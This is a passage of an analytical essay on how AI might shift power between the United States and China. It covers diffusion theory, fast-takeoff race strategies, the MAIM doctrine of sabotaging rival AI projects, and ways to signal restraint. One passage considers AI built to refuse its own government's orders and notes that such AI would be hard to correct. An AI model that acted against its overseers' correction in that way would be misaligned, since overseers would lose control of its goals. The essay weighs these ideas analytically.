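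The third case is Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and leading-sector theory implied that Japan would take the lead, as many Americans expected. Henry Kissinger warned that Japan's economic strength would eventually become military power, and a poll in the late 1980s found more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet threat. Japan's productivity had risen from about 30% of the American level to 90% or 95% (Ding has given both figures), but it stalled in the 1990s. Ding argues that Japan fell behind in using computers across its economy, especially in services, because it had too few software engineers. Its education ministry tried to control the curriculum centrally and built up a few elite programs. American universities designed their own courses, and the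 United States also attracted engineers from abroad.

The American and German case is the best evidence for Ding's theory, because the two theories predict different winners. The British case distinguishes them less clearly, because Britain led in both cotton and machinery. Ding acknowledges that Japan's stagnation had several causes, including fiscal and monetary policy. Three cases are also very few, and identifying which technology mattered is easier a century later than when governments are deciding what to fund.

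The Soviet Union's history supports Ding's theory but also shows its limits. The country had more science and engineering PhDs than the United States and spent heavily on research, but according to a 1969 CIA report that Ding cites, its planned economy was bad at spreading new methods. Soviet productivity stagnated. Even so, the country put the first satellite into orbit and remained a nuclear superpower until it collapsed. A state that can concentrate its best people on a few military projects may be dangerous for decades while it falls behind economically. Ding's theory is therefore more useful for predicting who will be richer in 2060 than for predicting whether someone could build a decisive weapon in 2030.

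In 2023 and 2024, Ding judged that China, too, was better at innovation than at diffusion. Its government has tried to introduce an AI major across its universities, whereas American universities decide for themselves whether AI needs its own school or belongs in computer science. Since those assessments, however, Beijing has pushed adoption much harder under its AI+ policy.

### Speed limits between a model and its effects

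Ding reasons from past technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the way organizations use AI. They divide the path to wide use into invention (new AI methods, such as language models), innovation (products built on those methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion. Progress can be fast at one stage and slow at the next.

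Safety is one reason organizations are slow to adopt AI. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis that had seemed accurate in its internal tests. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it flagged were ones doctors had already found. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, in areas such as criminal justice and child welfare, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old methods.

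Learning from the real world also takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, but developing them took over two decades. Developers could not safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road to learn from their crashes. In many organizations, nobody has written down the knowledge that an AI system would need. Firms may also refuse to give an AI company the knowledge they have recorded.

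Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would apply even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because most benefits and risks come from using AI. They doubt that progress will be that fast. Researchers already rely heavily on AI to develop AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this automation to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement takes off.

They also question how much a superintelligence could do that people with good AI tools could not. They predict that AI will not do much better than teams of trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, because such events are too random for anyone to forecast much more accurately. This prediction could be proved wrong within a few years. It matters for great-power politics because a government that could reliably predict its rival's moves would have a large advantage in a crisis.

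Predictions by a forecaster on the other side give their view some support. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, published predictions for the next five years. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that his technical predictions proved remarkably accurate, but that his predictions about AI's effects on society mostly did not. One forecaster's record is thin evidence, but it fits the view that AI's capabilities and its social effects follow different timetables. The accuracy of his technical predictions is also a reason to be careful about dismissing forecasts of rapid technical progress.

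Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, which is the essay's largest gap for readers interested in war. They explain that much of military AI is classified and that it has its own dynamics. Most of their evidence comes from hospitals, courts, roads and offices, where law and liability slow adoption.

### What armies have to change

The political scientist Michael Horowitz fills part of this gap in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that to adopt a major military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. Use typically follows an S-shaped curve, in which a few states adopt an innovation first, many follow, and the spread eventually levels off (*Book Review*, Yale Review of International Studies).

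The financial and organizational requirements of adopting an innovation favor different states. If an innovation is very expensive but fits the way armies already work, only rich states will adopt it. If it is cheap but forces an army to abandon established careers and routines, a smaller or younger force may adopt it sooner because it has fewer of them to abandon. A great power can therefore fall behind in using a technology that its own companies invented.

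*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) compares AI to "enabling" technologies such as electricity and the combustion engine, rather than to a specific weapon. The article concerns narrow AI, meaning systems designed for limited tasks. While an army can buy a stock of missiles, it has to decide separately how to use AI in intelligence, logistics, maintenance, targeting and planning, and each use needs data, trained staff and commanders who trust the results. Rivals will be able to copy most applications if armed forces can adapt commercial AI cheaply, but the first state to master military uses could stay ahead for longer if those uses need years of specialized work.

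International relations scholars had paid little attention to general-purpose technologies. For their 2021 paper *Engines of Power*, Ding and Allan Dafoe searched an academic database and found 365 articles that mentioned them. Economics accounted for 262 of these articles, and political science and international relations together accounted for 33. Theories of military innovation may therefore rely too much on examples such as nuclear weapons, which a small number of specialists can build and guard.

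In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre say American national security agencies lack early access to the newest models, buy things slowly and resist changing how they work. They think China has a structural advantage because its government can require companies to help the armed forces. This is plausible, but ordering companies to share technology overcomes only the first obstacle in Horowitz's theory. Officers still have to reorganize units around the technology, and an authoritarian army may find it hard to give junior staff the freedom to experiment.

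### Rivalry with no finish line

If this view is right, the United States and China are in a long competition that neither can win permanently. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, contrast it with the race to the moon, which had an obvious end. An AI lead lasts only until competitors catch up, and a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission.

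Competitors have often caught up quickly. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Companies also copy each other by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

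A four-month delay can be evidence for gradual change because the know-how for building AI can spread quickly between countries while the use of AI spreads slowly within each of them. Fast copying and slow adoption together support the diffusion view better than either would alone, because fast copying makes a technical lead hard to keep and slow adoption makes it hard to turn that lead into power before it disappears.

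Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. A few producers have stayed ahead in these fields for decades because rivals would need enormous investment and manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a published paper. This helps explain why governments fight so hard over chips, including through US export controls, when they can do little to contain ideas. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call these controls a modest measure but expect them to delay access to dangerous capabilities by a few months at most.

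The United States and China also compete for other countries' markets. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." The "stack" is everything AI runs on, from chips and data centers to technical standards. Kahl and Mitre fear that American investors will concentrate on wealthy partners while China offers developing countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America subsidized systems that are good enough. Early sales could bring lasting influence, because a country that builds its public services on one supplier's equipment may find it expensive to switch.

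At home, countries compete through their people and institutions. Ding would fund community colleges, access to computing power for ordinary universities, and vouchers that help small companies learn from leading ones. Ding also wants countries to stay open to foreign trade, since even the most advanced economies get most of their productivity gains from ideas developed elsewhere. Kahl and Mitre also recommend broad adoption, but they put more weight on strict export controls and tighter security at AI laboratories. Broad adoption and tight security conflict when a visa rule or research restriction that stops spies also keeps out engineers.

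Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for this rivalry to make civilian AI less safe. They compare it to nuclear power, which never produced the kind of arms race that nuclear weapons did. A government that lets companies use unsafe AI in its hospitals mostly harms its own citizens, so it gains nothing by being more reckless than its neighbor. But fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders, and a badly designed AI system could also cause damage abroad. A government might also accept accidents at home to help its companies beat foreign competitors, though Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no sign of a reckless rush to adopt AI.

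### How a slow transition could still end in war

If the 40-point fall in the worked example of preventive war were spread evenly over forty years, it would come to one point a year. That is far below the 5.6 points at which the declining state would fight, unless its leaders are extraordinarily patient. But real shifts in power are uneven, and the period that Ding uses to test the theory ended in a world war. The United States overtook Britain without fighting it. Germany also rose over several decades, but in 1914 it went to war with Britain and with Russia, whose growth it feared. Both rising powers had time to adjust, so time alone cannot explain why only the United States stayed at peace with Britain.

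Slow change can also leave some countries defenseless. According to the Center for a New American Security (2021), China produced about a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1790, and Europe and India about a quarter each. By 1900, Europe produced 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%. Europeans turned this advantage into military power and, by 1914, occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. The industrial revolution took more than a century, but the countries that failed to adopt its technology still lost their independence or much of their territory. A gradual spread of AI might keep the peace between the United States and China but still be very bad for states that neither of them needs.

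Trade gives states a reason to avoid war, but it also lets one state hurt another by cutting off something it can't replace. Political scientists call this weaponized interdependence. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off the supply in the summer of 1941. Japanese leaders knew their reserves would run down, and they chose to fight while their navy still had fuel. The embargo had turned a long-term weakness into a rapid decline. A state that relied on foreign chips or cloud computing for its power grid and its army could face a similar choice if its supplier cut it off in a crisis. Even if AI had spread gradually, the cutoff could shift power quickly enough to lead to war.

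Leaders who wrongly believe they are in a dangerous race can also start one. Arbel and Tokson argue that each side sees the other's investment as aggressive and responds by investing more, which confirms the other's fears. This could lead to a preventive attack on a weapon that would never have worked. Slow diffusion would reduce the real danger but wouldn't necessarily correct the leaders' mistaken belief.

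### AI that does the adopting

Unlike an electric motor, AI that matched people at most cognitive work could do much of the work of redesigning a factory, training its workers and explaining to the owner why the old layout wasted money. It could do this in thousands of firms at once. It could also replace the ordinary engineers on whom Ding's theory depends. A country with enough computing power might then gain a huge technical workforce without waiting a generation for its colleges to train one. The country that invented the best AI would also have the best skill infrastructure, so being first would matter more than Ding's theory suggests.

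In the invented example of countries A and B, suppose rapid progress raised the benefit of A's AI from 50% to 500% before B could copy it. A would then gain 100% while still using AI in only a fifth of its economy, against 24% for B. The gap would be even larger if the AI also helped A's firms adopt it faster. Ding's conclusion requires that the best AI not get far ahead of everyone else's, but people who expect a fast takeoff think it will.

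Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether earlier technologies are a good guide to AI. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people turned to brain work when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what they will turn to when machines replace brain work. If AI has no close precedent, the forty years that electricity took to spread are weak evidence of how long AI will take.

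Ding considers the objection reasonable but expects reality to be "a little messier." People will still have to monitor AI systems, decide where to use them and reorganize work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that a brilliant AI consultant can't shorten a drug trial, and it can't learn what a firm's staff know unless someone tells it. Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI research can accelerate for long without more chips and electricity. They also expect a leader's competitors to catch up once the competitors' systems start to improve themselves.

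This reply is weaker where one owner can order a change and accept the failures than where many people have to agree first. An AI company can automate its own research without asking a regulator, and a government at war can waive its safety rules. Arbel and Tokson report that Russia and Ukraine have both used drones that identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of organizational adoption. An intelligence service that used AI to break into a rival's networks would need a capable model and a small team, and could start long before the rest of its country had learned to use AI well.

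The case for gradual diffusion is therefore considerably stronger for national wealth than for cyberattacks or a secret research program. The two pictures of AI lead to different kinds of politics, although a real competition could combine them:

| | Fast takeoff | Gradual diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| **What is contested** | Control of the first AI that can automate AI research | Chips, talent, standards, export markets and use across the economy and armed forces |
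| **Tempo** | Months or a few years | Decades, though rivals may copy a new model within months |
| **Value of being first** | Possibly decisive and permanent | Modest and temporary unless wide use follows |
| **Main instruments** | Secrecy, emergency spending on computing power, sabotage and threats of force | Education, industrial policy, export controls, trade deals and military reform |
| **Room to correct errors** | Very little, because a rival may gain a lasting lead first | Considerable, though lost industries and dependence on a supplier are hard to reverse |
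| **Typical route to conflict** | Preventive attack by a state that expects to fall hopelessly behind | Long rivalry that turns violent after economic coercion or a crisis over something else |

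## Strategies for those who expect a fast takeoff

A government that expects a fast takeoff has to choose a strategy before it knows how fast the takeoff will be. It could try to reach superintelligence well before anyone else. It could threaten to sabotage any country that tries to get there alone. Or it could accept that one side may get ahead, and try to keep the other side from panicking. Most of the detailed proposals are advice to Washington, but it helps to read them as an official in Beijing might, because a strategy that gives Chinese leaders a stronger reason to attack could cause the disaster its supporters want to avoid.

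### Winning by a wide margin

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for winning the race to superintelligence in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence would be like having billions of brilliant scientists and engineers who never sleep, and that it could produce a century of military progress in less than ten years. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years better. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

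Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had spent decades building and practicing with its equipment. The war therefore shows what a large gap between two armies can do, but not how quickly a lead in AI would produce one.

Aschenbrenner does not expect the United States to keep its lead automatically. In the decade before his essay, China added about as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has, so it could probably build larger data centers. Better algorithms might help American companies as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but the companies' security was so poor that China could steal the algorithms or the finished AI system. Aschenbrenner therefore wants the laboratories locked down quickly.

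A large lead is also supposed to make AI safer. Developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of a takeoff to check that they can control their systems. A country two years ahead could do this and still be eighteen months ahead, but a country two months ahead would lose its lead. Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty "fanciful," because any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also understand how much it could gain by secretly breaking it.

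A lead can help with safety, but only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. An American president who shared Aschenbrenner's belief that a few months could be decisive would be very reluctant to give up six months, and nothing in the strategy would require the president to do so.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar strategy, which he called an "entente," in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep the most advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the economic benefits with more and more countries in return for their support. This would isolate its adversaries until they preferred to accept the same bargain and stop competing. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reports that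 some supporters privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China." He considers it bad for American security, whatever one thinks of its aims.

Both plans look alarming from Beijing because they imply that the United States intends to become strong enough to disarm China and discuss terms afterwards. Aschenbrenner's plan succeeds only if China's chances of winning a war fall much faster than the 5.6 percentage points a year that led to war in the earlier worked example. The promise to share the benefits does little to help, because of the commitment problem. Chip controls may even make matters worse. China has a reason to wait if it expects that it might catch up, and it would lose that reason if the controls worked.

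Pausing for safety could also create a dangerous period. Chinese leaders would know that they were behind and that the United States had paused just short of an overwhelming advantage. They would have less reason to attack if they could confirm the pause was real and use it to catch up. Otherwise, the pause would only give them longer to decide whether to strike.

*The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, as the case for racing assumes, then racing to build it is likely to provoke the other great powers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they conclude that such a race would be more dangerous for international stability than the nuclear arms race. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that describing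 AI as a struggle for national survival makes governments more likely to treat it as one.

Supporters of winning first think China will race anyway once it understands what is at stake, so American restraint would only change who wins. They also think an authoritarian government with superintelligence could make its rule permanent by replacing soldiers and police officers, who might disobey, with machines that won't. If they are right, some added risk of war may be worth accepting. But their argument relies on the prediction that China will race anyway, which the public evidence did not support in 2025 and which American racing could make come true.

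According to Aalborg University's reading notes on the essay, Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment fund, Situational Awareness LP, which manages over $1.5 billion. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review, Philipp Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have held up much better than those about politics. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over the leading laboratories and tighten security. Instead, a series of commercial deals followed, and export controls were loosened. This is also a problem for his strategy, since a lead is unlikely to last two years if China can buy or steal the technology behind it.

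Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes powerful AI as a turbulent rite of passage for humanity. According to The Decoder, its central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That limit might reassure their own citizens about surveillance and propaganda, but it would reassure Beijing much less, because a country can respect its citizens' rights and still overpower its enemies. The Decoder also notes that critics point to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract, which Chinese officials are unlikely to overlook.

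### Letting nobody win alone

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, share Aschenbrenner's view of what superintelligence could do but think the other great powers would not let one country build it unopposed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it, because a rival in control could dominate everyone else and an uncontrolled AI would itself be a danger. They expect a state that foresaw this threat to try to disable the project.

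They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They predict that states will threaten to sabotage any bid for sole control of superintelligence, and they recommend making those threats clear and orderly to prevent an accidental war. Their wider strategy also includes staying competitive and keeping dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the case to general readers, calls American dependence on Taiwan for AI chips a "glaring vulnerability."

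The threats would escalate in steps. A worried state would begin by spying on its rival's project and quietly interfering with training. If that failed, it might attack the project's computers openly, then damage data centers or their power supply, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The early steps are important because the rival can learn from them how seriously the worried state takes the matter while both can still negotiate.

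A lagging government normally has to choose between starting a war and accepting whatever its rival does next. MAIM gives it an option in between, which is to sabotage the rival's AI projects. If sabotage can stop its position from getting much worse without much harm to itself, it has less reason to fight now. But the delay would have to be long, since the 40-point fall in the worked example had to take more than seven years to avoid war. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by six months. Stretching the 40-point fall from one year to eighteen months would still leave a fall of about 27 points a year. Sabotage would therefore have to continue for years or lead to an agreement.

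Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM is a temporary measure. They want it to hold off a race for some years while states develop ways to verify that nobody is cheating.

Even this needs several things to go right. First, a government has to notice its rival's bid in time. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest watching for an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without people. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. The government might also misread what it observes. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so Chinese intelligence agencies could describe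 an American project accurately and still underestimate it.

Sabotage also has to work, and at present it probably would, because the leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that are too large and hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that many companies have weak security and depend on fragile supply chains. A country could protect itself by spreading its training across many sites or building hardened ones, but this would take time and money it could have spent on better AI.

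Finally, the victim's retaliation has to stay limited. Governments already tolerate a good deal of hacking, but they would react very differently to missile strikes on their territory. Delaney points out that data centers are so tied to the economy and the armed forces that an attack might seem more hostile than the attacker intended. A state that sabotaged its rival while racing ahead with its own AI would be especially likely to provoke a fight, so it would do better to offer to slow down too.

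Delaney thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it sabotages American AI enough to delay it by six months and, if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but they show that a plausible scenario can be fairly unlikely when it depends on several steps.

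### Where MAIM's critics are strongest

The same month, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published a detailed response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubted that the threat was credible and worried about what would happen if governments took it seriously.

Their most practical objection is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Michael Mazarr makes this point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay that restates the group's criticisms. The objection is convincing for physical attacks but less convincing for sabotage by hackers or corrupt insiders, who may need to reach only one important project. The damage they do is usually easier to repair, though, and a company that has recovered once will be harder to penetrate again.

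Rehman and colleagues also ask why the threat would deter anyone. A country that gives up its superintelligence project loses the project, and a country that continues and suffers sabotage loses the project too. It may as well try. Suppose that success is worth 100, stopping is worth 0, and sabotage has a 90% chance of working. If sabotage does no other harm, continuing is worth 10 on average:

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10

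The country stops only if sabotage would also make it lose something besides the project, and in this case that extra loss has to be more than about 11. If sabotage works only half the time, the extra loss has to be more than 100.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would help even if a rival insisted on racing. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, and its refusal to negotiate would show others that it was hostile. They also expect the threat to steer developers away from the riskiest methods. These are real benefits, but the rival would still be racing, so MAIM would not have deterred it. A better reply is that stopping need not be worth 0. If a country that stopped could be sure that its rival had stopped as well, it might gain enough to make the choice easy. MAIM would then depend on verified mutual limits, and the threat of sabotage would mainly serve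 to get both sides to negotiate.

Critics and supporters also disagree about whether deterrence needs a precise line. It is fairly easy to tell whether a country has tested a nuclear bomb. But if AI did a quarter of a company's research one year, half the next and nearly all of it the year after, nobody could say which day the danger began, and the company might stay just within what its rivals would tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, though no one has tested how destructive it would have to be. However, a growing share of automated research inside a company is much easier to miss or deny than a cyberattack that takes down the power grid.

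The most serious objection is that MAIM could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Each government would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia," a phrase Mazarr quotes from the 2025 response, and might attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja say critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They are partly right, since a government that feared superintelligence would be tempted by sabotage even without the doctrine. But an official doctrine would change how governments interpret accidents. If a fire stopped a major training run, officials would be quicker to blame a rival that had published a plan for such attacks. Mazarr also thinks neither government currently sees the contest this way, and if he is right, adopting MAIM now could lead them to do so.

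MAIM and the winning-first strategy lead to opposite advice about security. Aschenbrenner wants laboratories that China cannot penetrate. Delaney explains that someone who favored MAIM might stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what a laboratory was doing and stop it without missiles. They might also put data centers far from cities and military bases. But a laboratory that Chinese intelligence can penetrate may also be open to North Korea or a criminal gang, which would undermine the effort to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

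Schmidt, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, has since changed his mind about how much attention AGI should get. He and Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* that Americans should stop obsessing over it, in an article discussed in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. Hendrycks has continued to defend the proposal.

### Promising not to use a lead

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think this rules out trust too quickly. They ask whether the United States could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They doubt that AI will provide such an advantage, but a rival's mistaken fear of one could still start a war. Restraint would be in America's own interest, because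 even a war that it won against China would be extremely damaging. The United States sometimes showed similar restraint during the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

The obvious approach is to make a promise, but China would have two good reasons to doubt it.

A penalty that would hurt the United States today might matter little to it after a takeoff. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. If the United States agreed to forfeit a sum equal to 10% of its current annual output for breaking its word, and its economy then grew tenfold, the penalty would fall to 1% of its output.

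The second is the type-shift problem. The American government that makes the promise may be sincere, but a later one may have different aims, and the same officials may become more ambitious once they have power nobody has had before. Chinese intelligence could read every private message in the White House today and still not learn what a future president would do with superintelligence.

Patell and Guest use a simple model to find which signals could overcome these doubts. In it, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and China does not know which. The United States sends a signal, and China then decides whether to start a preventive war. If China waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. To use invented numbers, suppose that dominating China is worth 100 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one, and that war would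 lower the United States' payoff by 40.

Suppose the United States spends 30 on a gesture of goodwill. This is a sunk cost, which it can't recover whatever it does next. An aggressive government would still gain 100 by dominating China, so the gesture doesn't change what it will do. The gesture also reveals little about the government's intentions. A restrained government would pay up to 40 for it if that prevented a war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 140, because it would avoid the war and then dominate China. The more Washington spent, the more suspicious Beijing should be. Costs that a state has to keep paying however it behaves, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, have the same weakness.

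A public pledge is more useful because it has a cost only if the government breaks it. Political scientists call this tying hands. The condition in the model is

V ≤ m

where V is what an aggressive government would gain from domination and m is the penalty for breaking the pledge. In the example, the penalty has to be at least 100. Embarrassment is unlikely to be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, particularly if the country had gained by it.

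The United States could also back its promises with something valuable that it would lose if it broke them. Patell and Guest suggest housing a large number of American AI chips in a country that Washington has little control over. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Unlike a pledge, this arrangement could deter an attack even if breaking the promise would outrage no one. It would work only if the chips were valuable enough and the host could act before American forces took them back. As Patell and Guest admit, the United States seems very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

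They also consider removing the option, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. American developers might build AI that refuses to help attack another country's sovereignty, even if the president orders it to. If China could be sure that this worked, it would have less to fear from that AI. But nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse such requests reliably, and China would also have to be sure that the United States wasn't hiding another AI without this restriction. Even an AI that refused to plan an attack might invent a material or a sensor that made one possible.

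Each AI system would also have to pass the restriction on to the next one it helped build. Researchers usually want to be able to correct an AI system's goals if they turn out to be wrong, but this guarantee works only if nobody can change them. Reassuring China in this way might therefore increase the risk of losing control of AI.

More modest steps are available sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their AI to behave. Congress could take a larger role in decisions about war. Presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran's nuclear program in 2025 without congressional approval, so a president's promise of restraint currently has little legal backing. New laws would need careful wording to cover attacks by AI systems. A 2014 bill would have covered combat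 by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, but an AI attack might last only a few hours and involve no soldiers.

Such laws help most with the type-shift problem, since they can outlast the officials who pass them, but Congress can repeal them. They do less about the power shift. And if Washington suddenly announced strict rules for AI superweapons, Beijing might conclude that the United States was about to have some.

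### When a rival is unsure

The model's harsh result depends on the assumption that China is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage. In practice, Chinese leaders would be unsure whether such an advantage was possible, whether the United States would gain it, and whether Washington would use it against them. Patell and Guest argue that this uncertainty makes restraint much more practical, because Washington only has to make waiting look better than war to Chinese leaders, not remove their every doubt.

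Suppose that China would lose 40 units of value in a preventive war, and 100 if the United States gained a decisive advantage and used it against China. Chinese leaders think there is an 80% chance that an American government with such an advantage would use it against them. If they are certain that the United States will gain one, they expect to lose 80 by waiting, so they attack. Washington would have to lower their estimate to below 40% to prevent this.

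Now suppose they think there is a 70% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, an 80% chance that the United States will get it. The expected loss from waiting is much smaller:

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 ≈ 45

China still attacks, but the decision is close. Washington could keep the peace by lowering China's 80% estimate to about 71%, which a few credible laws and steady diplomacy might achieve. If China expects to catch up in five years, it may need to believe in American restraint for only that long.

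Leaders may not multiply probabilities so calmly when their country's survival is at stake. Reassurance also depends on doubt about the danger, and that doubt would shrink during a fast takeoff with each American breakthrough. Washington would therefore have to make its commitments early, when they would be most likely to work but seem least necessary. American officials and executives could also help by no longer saying that the winner of the race will dominate the world.

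Delaney is less hopeful than Patell and Guest, partly because the United States has overthrown foreign governments before. Delaney's one reason for comfort is that even a country sure to win might decide that conquering China was a waste of effort when it could grow rich by trading with China.

### Making a lead matter less

A lagging country would need fewer promises if it could survive its rival's lead. Some researchers at RAND now emphasize resilience for this reason.

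Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is called "Resilient Equilibrium." The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs and cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also watch foreign AI programs closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect its power grid, computer networks and other essential systems. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace then rested on each side's secure ability to strike back, not on threats to strike first.

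Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Someone who expects a fast takeoff will therefore find the plan less convincing, although Mazarr intends it to absorb some sudden shocks too. Another weakness is that the promise not to attack AI programs mainly protects whichever country is ahead. China would be giving up its best means of stopping an American breakthrough, and would have little reason to agree unless the rest of the plan made it much less afraid of one.

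*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes its name from nuclear planning. A missile force that can "ride out" an attack does not have to fire at the first warning, because it will still be there afterwards. The paper proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and get better at countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster however the race goes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. A July 2026 RAND paper makes the related economic argument that AI's value to a country depends on how much is left after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that reached AGI second but handled it better might still end up ahead.

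Resilience addresses the reason for preventive war most directly, because it reduces the shift in power. If better defenses cut the 40-point fall in the worked example to 5 points, the lagging state would have no reason to attack, even if the rising state promised nothing about the future. But it is hard to build defenses against weapons nobody has seen yet. A country could protect its power grid and military communications in advance, but during a fast takeoff it might have only months to respond to anything new.

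MAIM's supporters and the RAND researchers disagree most clearly about protecting data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, while Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and defend them. The effect of protection depends on who is protecting what. China would have less to fear from an American lead if it made its nuclear forces and power grid harder to attack. But if the United States buried its most advanced data centers, China would lose the chance to stop American AI projects by sabotage. Chinese leaders who expected the United States to dominate them would then have to choose between war and submission. If they did not expect that, burying the data centers would make war less likely, because attacking them in a crisis over Taiwan would achieve less.

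## How quickly AI progress becomes national power

China has reason to fear domination by an American superintelligence only if AI speeds up AI research, the leading country keeps its lead, and its better AI makes it richer or better armed before others catch up. People used to argue about these three conditions mostly from theory and history. Since 2025 there has been some direct evidence, although much more of it is about AI companies than about economies or armies.

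### The loop and what could stall it

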